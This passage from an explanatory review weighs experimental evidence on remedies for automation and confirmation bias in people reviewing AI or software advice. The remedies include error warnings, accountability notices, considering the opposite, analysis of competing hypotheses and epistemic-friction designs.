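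Participants who were sceptical of AI were more accurate than those who liked it, mainly because they missed fewer errors. However, more than half of the scored values were wrong, so people inclined to answer "incorrect" had an advantage in this test that they would lose with a more reliable system. Employers should consider this before selecting sceptics as reviewers.

A simpler remedy is to warn people before they begin. Kupfer and colleagues asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard rated the applicants, but for each job it overrated two of them and underrated a third because it had failed to recognise an academic title. One group read that similar systems make errors and that participants should check all the relevant information. Another read that European data-protection law made them responsible for the decision,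 and that they would have to explain their reasoning. A control group read only how the dashboard worked.

The warning about errors increased some kinds of checking. In the first task, warned participants opened an average of 15.2 pages of detail about the applicants, compared with 8.3 in the control group. In the second, they spent an average of 32 seconds reading transcripts of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot, compared with 15 in the control group. But the planted errors were visible on the pages about the applicants' backgrounds, not in the transcripts, so participants seem to have spent the extra time in the second task on the wrong material.

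The warning did not significantly improve the selections:

| Instruction | Correct choices out of 5, first job | Correct choices out of 5, second job |
|---|---|---|
| Basic information | 4.10 | 4.46 |
| Warning about errors | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| Notice of responsibility | 4.16 | 4.19 |

Scores were so high that there was little room for improvement, and the sample was too small to detect a modest effect. Warned participants rated their decisions more highly than the control group did, but two of the four questions behind that rating were about how thoroughly they had checked, so the rating partly measured effort. Even so, a warning that makes people feel more careful without making them more accurate could do harm.

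In the study by Kupfer and colleagues, the notice of responsibility had no significant effect on checking or on the selections. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an earlier flight-simulation experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which accountability reduced both omission and commission errors, but only among people who had to answer for their accuracy or their overall performance. A general reminder of legal duties may be too vague for people to know what to do differently. Kupfer and colleagues may also have missed an effect, since their results are compatible with the notice leading people to open as many as eight extra pages.

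These trials are consistent with the 2010 review's conclusion that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, because no instruction eliminated the errors. But the accountability result suggests that the right instruction can reduce them.

### Changing the reasoning

Some remedies change how people think about the evidence, without changing the software. *Considering the Opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) repeated the death-penalty experiment with two new sets of instructions. Telling students to be as objective and unbiased as possible made no difference. Other students were told to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. These students no longer favoured the study that supported their view, and their attitudes did not polarise.

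Both instructions asked for fairness, but only one explained how to achieve it. The operator could use that method by asking whether she would trust the altitude reading if it showed the aircraft descending.

O'Brien tried a similar instruction on people who had named a suspect early. Asking them why they might be wrong reduced their bias, but asking them to name more suspects did not. This result casts doubt on remedies that only add alternatives and fits Benk and Miller's finding that alternatives did not undo the effect of a recommendation.

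Asking people for too many objections can backfire. In *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker asked people to list ways a past event could have turned out differently. People who had to list ten found it difficult and came to see the actual outcome as more inevitable, apparently because they took the difficulty as a sign that there were few alternatives. The experiment concerned hindsight, but a doctor who struggles to think of a tenth objection to her diagnosis might similarly conclude that there are few objections to it.

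Intelligence agencies teach a more elaborate method, the analysis of competing hypotheses, which the CIA analyst Richards Heuer developed. An analyst lists all plausible hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis. She favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most evidence for it. This should counteract positive testing, because an item that fits every hypothesis no longer counts as support for the one she already preferred.

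Trials of the analysis of competing hypotheses have been disappointing. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008) gave 24 people a large body of evidence about an explosion aboard the battleship USS Iowa. The method reduced confirmation bias only among those with no professional experience of analysis. In *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not. The analysts trained in the method skipped some of its steps, the evidence on whether it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made judgements less consistent. Martha Whitesmith's 2019 experiment found no significant reduction in confirmation bias.

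One weakness of the method may be how it counts evidence. Suppose three readings are each 1.5 times as likely from an attacker as from an airliner, and a civil radio reply is 45 times as likely from an airliner as from an attacker. A simple count favours "attacker", because three items count against "airliner" and only one against "attacker". But together the likelihood ratios favour "airliner" by about 13 to 1. Versions of the method that weight the evidence can avoid this mistake, but only if the analyst judges the weights well, and her bias may affect those judgements too.

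*Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018), which seems to draw on the same 50 analysts, found that those who used the method were slightly less accurate than those who didn't. The researchers had much more success with a statistical correction, which cut the average error by 61 per cent. They adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent, then combined those of several analysts. The correction takes the analysts almost no extra time, but it requires several people to judge the same case independently and can't remove a mistake they all share.

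### Epistemic friction

Jovchevski and colleagues propose "epistemic friction", design features that make it harder to accept a system's output without thinking. They call automation bias weak when people don't consult readily available contrary evidence, and strong when people know of such evidence but follow the system anyway. Making evidence easier to find might cure the weak form but not the strong one.

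A "Reflection Machine" asks the user questions, such as why the system gave this answer, whether another interpretation is possible and what it may have overlooked. A "defeater" is a signal that the output may be unreliable. It requires the user to examine other evidence before deciding.

The argument is philosophical, and no trial of either tool is reported with it. The nearest evidence comes from designs that share part of the mechanism. The obstacles in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment reduced reliance on wrong advice, and a falling confidence reading in the icing simulator resembles a defeater. The veterinary radiologists also faced an obstacle, but it reduced their agreement with both right and wrong advice.

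In Beck and colleagues' experiment, participants rejected the AI's answer less when doing so took extra work. Jovchevski and colleagues make a similar point about organisations that require staff to justify every departure from a system. Friction discourages whichever choice it makes harder, so an obstacle to accepting advice will prevent some correct decisions as well as wrong ones.

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that there is little risk of a Reflection Machine being biased too, because it asks questions instead of stating facts. This underestimates how much a question can suggest. "Could this be an airliner?" directs the operator's attention as effectively as a label, and a tool that asked it only when she disagreed with the program would push her towards agreement. Jovchevski and colleagues also accept that people may answer compulsory questions mechanically, and say that the tools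 can make reflection more likely but cannot guarantee it.

The proposal covers only tasks without severe time pressure. Where people must decide within seconds, the proposal is to move the reflection to an earlier stage, such as mission planning. At Minab, reviewers had at least a day, and asking how old the record was might have taken seconds. Aboard the warship, earlier reflection would mean agreeing before the watch which observations would rule out an attack.

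### Which remedy for which bias

Most of the trials measured accuracy, reliance or checking, and few measured the three biases directly. Sorting the remedies by what researchers tested leaves large gaps:

| Bias | Tested | Tested under time pressure | Only asserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias | Considering the opposite helped; comparing hypotheses had mixed or no effect; naming a suspect early made it worse | Deciding before the advice, but only for its effect on speed and accuracy | Reflection Machines |
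| Assimilation bias | Asking why a suspect might be the wrong one, which reduced a mixture of biases | None directly; updated confidence in simulated flight comes closest | Defeaters; recording observations before a verdict |
| Omitted-evidence bias | Prompts about what a model lacks, with mixed results | None | Asking what the system overlooked; listing absent evidence |

Of the remedies for confirmation bias, considering the opposite has the best evidence, and asking a single question takes little time. But the students who used it were reading about the death penalty without time pressure or advice from software. A hurried user might skip the question or answer it without thinking, so the remedy needs a trial in which users face a deadline and the system is sometimes wrong.

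The icing simulator is the most relevant setting for assimilation bias. Its pilots had to act while the aircraft was in trouble, and a display of updated confidence helped them abandon a response that had failed. In a stronger test, researchers would also ask the pilots what they thought the aircraft's behaviour meant. If pilots with the updated display changed their response but still misread the aircraft, the display would limit the harm from the bias without removing it.

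The prompts about missing information described which inputs a model never receives, but did not indicate that something was missing from the case at hand, such as the day's delays on the operator's list of flights. A notice reading "delays not included" would take about a second to read and would appear only when it applied. It would be one of the least time-consuming remedies to test under a deadline, and an experiment could compare responses to the same incomplete list with and without the notice.
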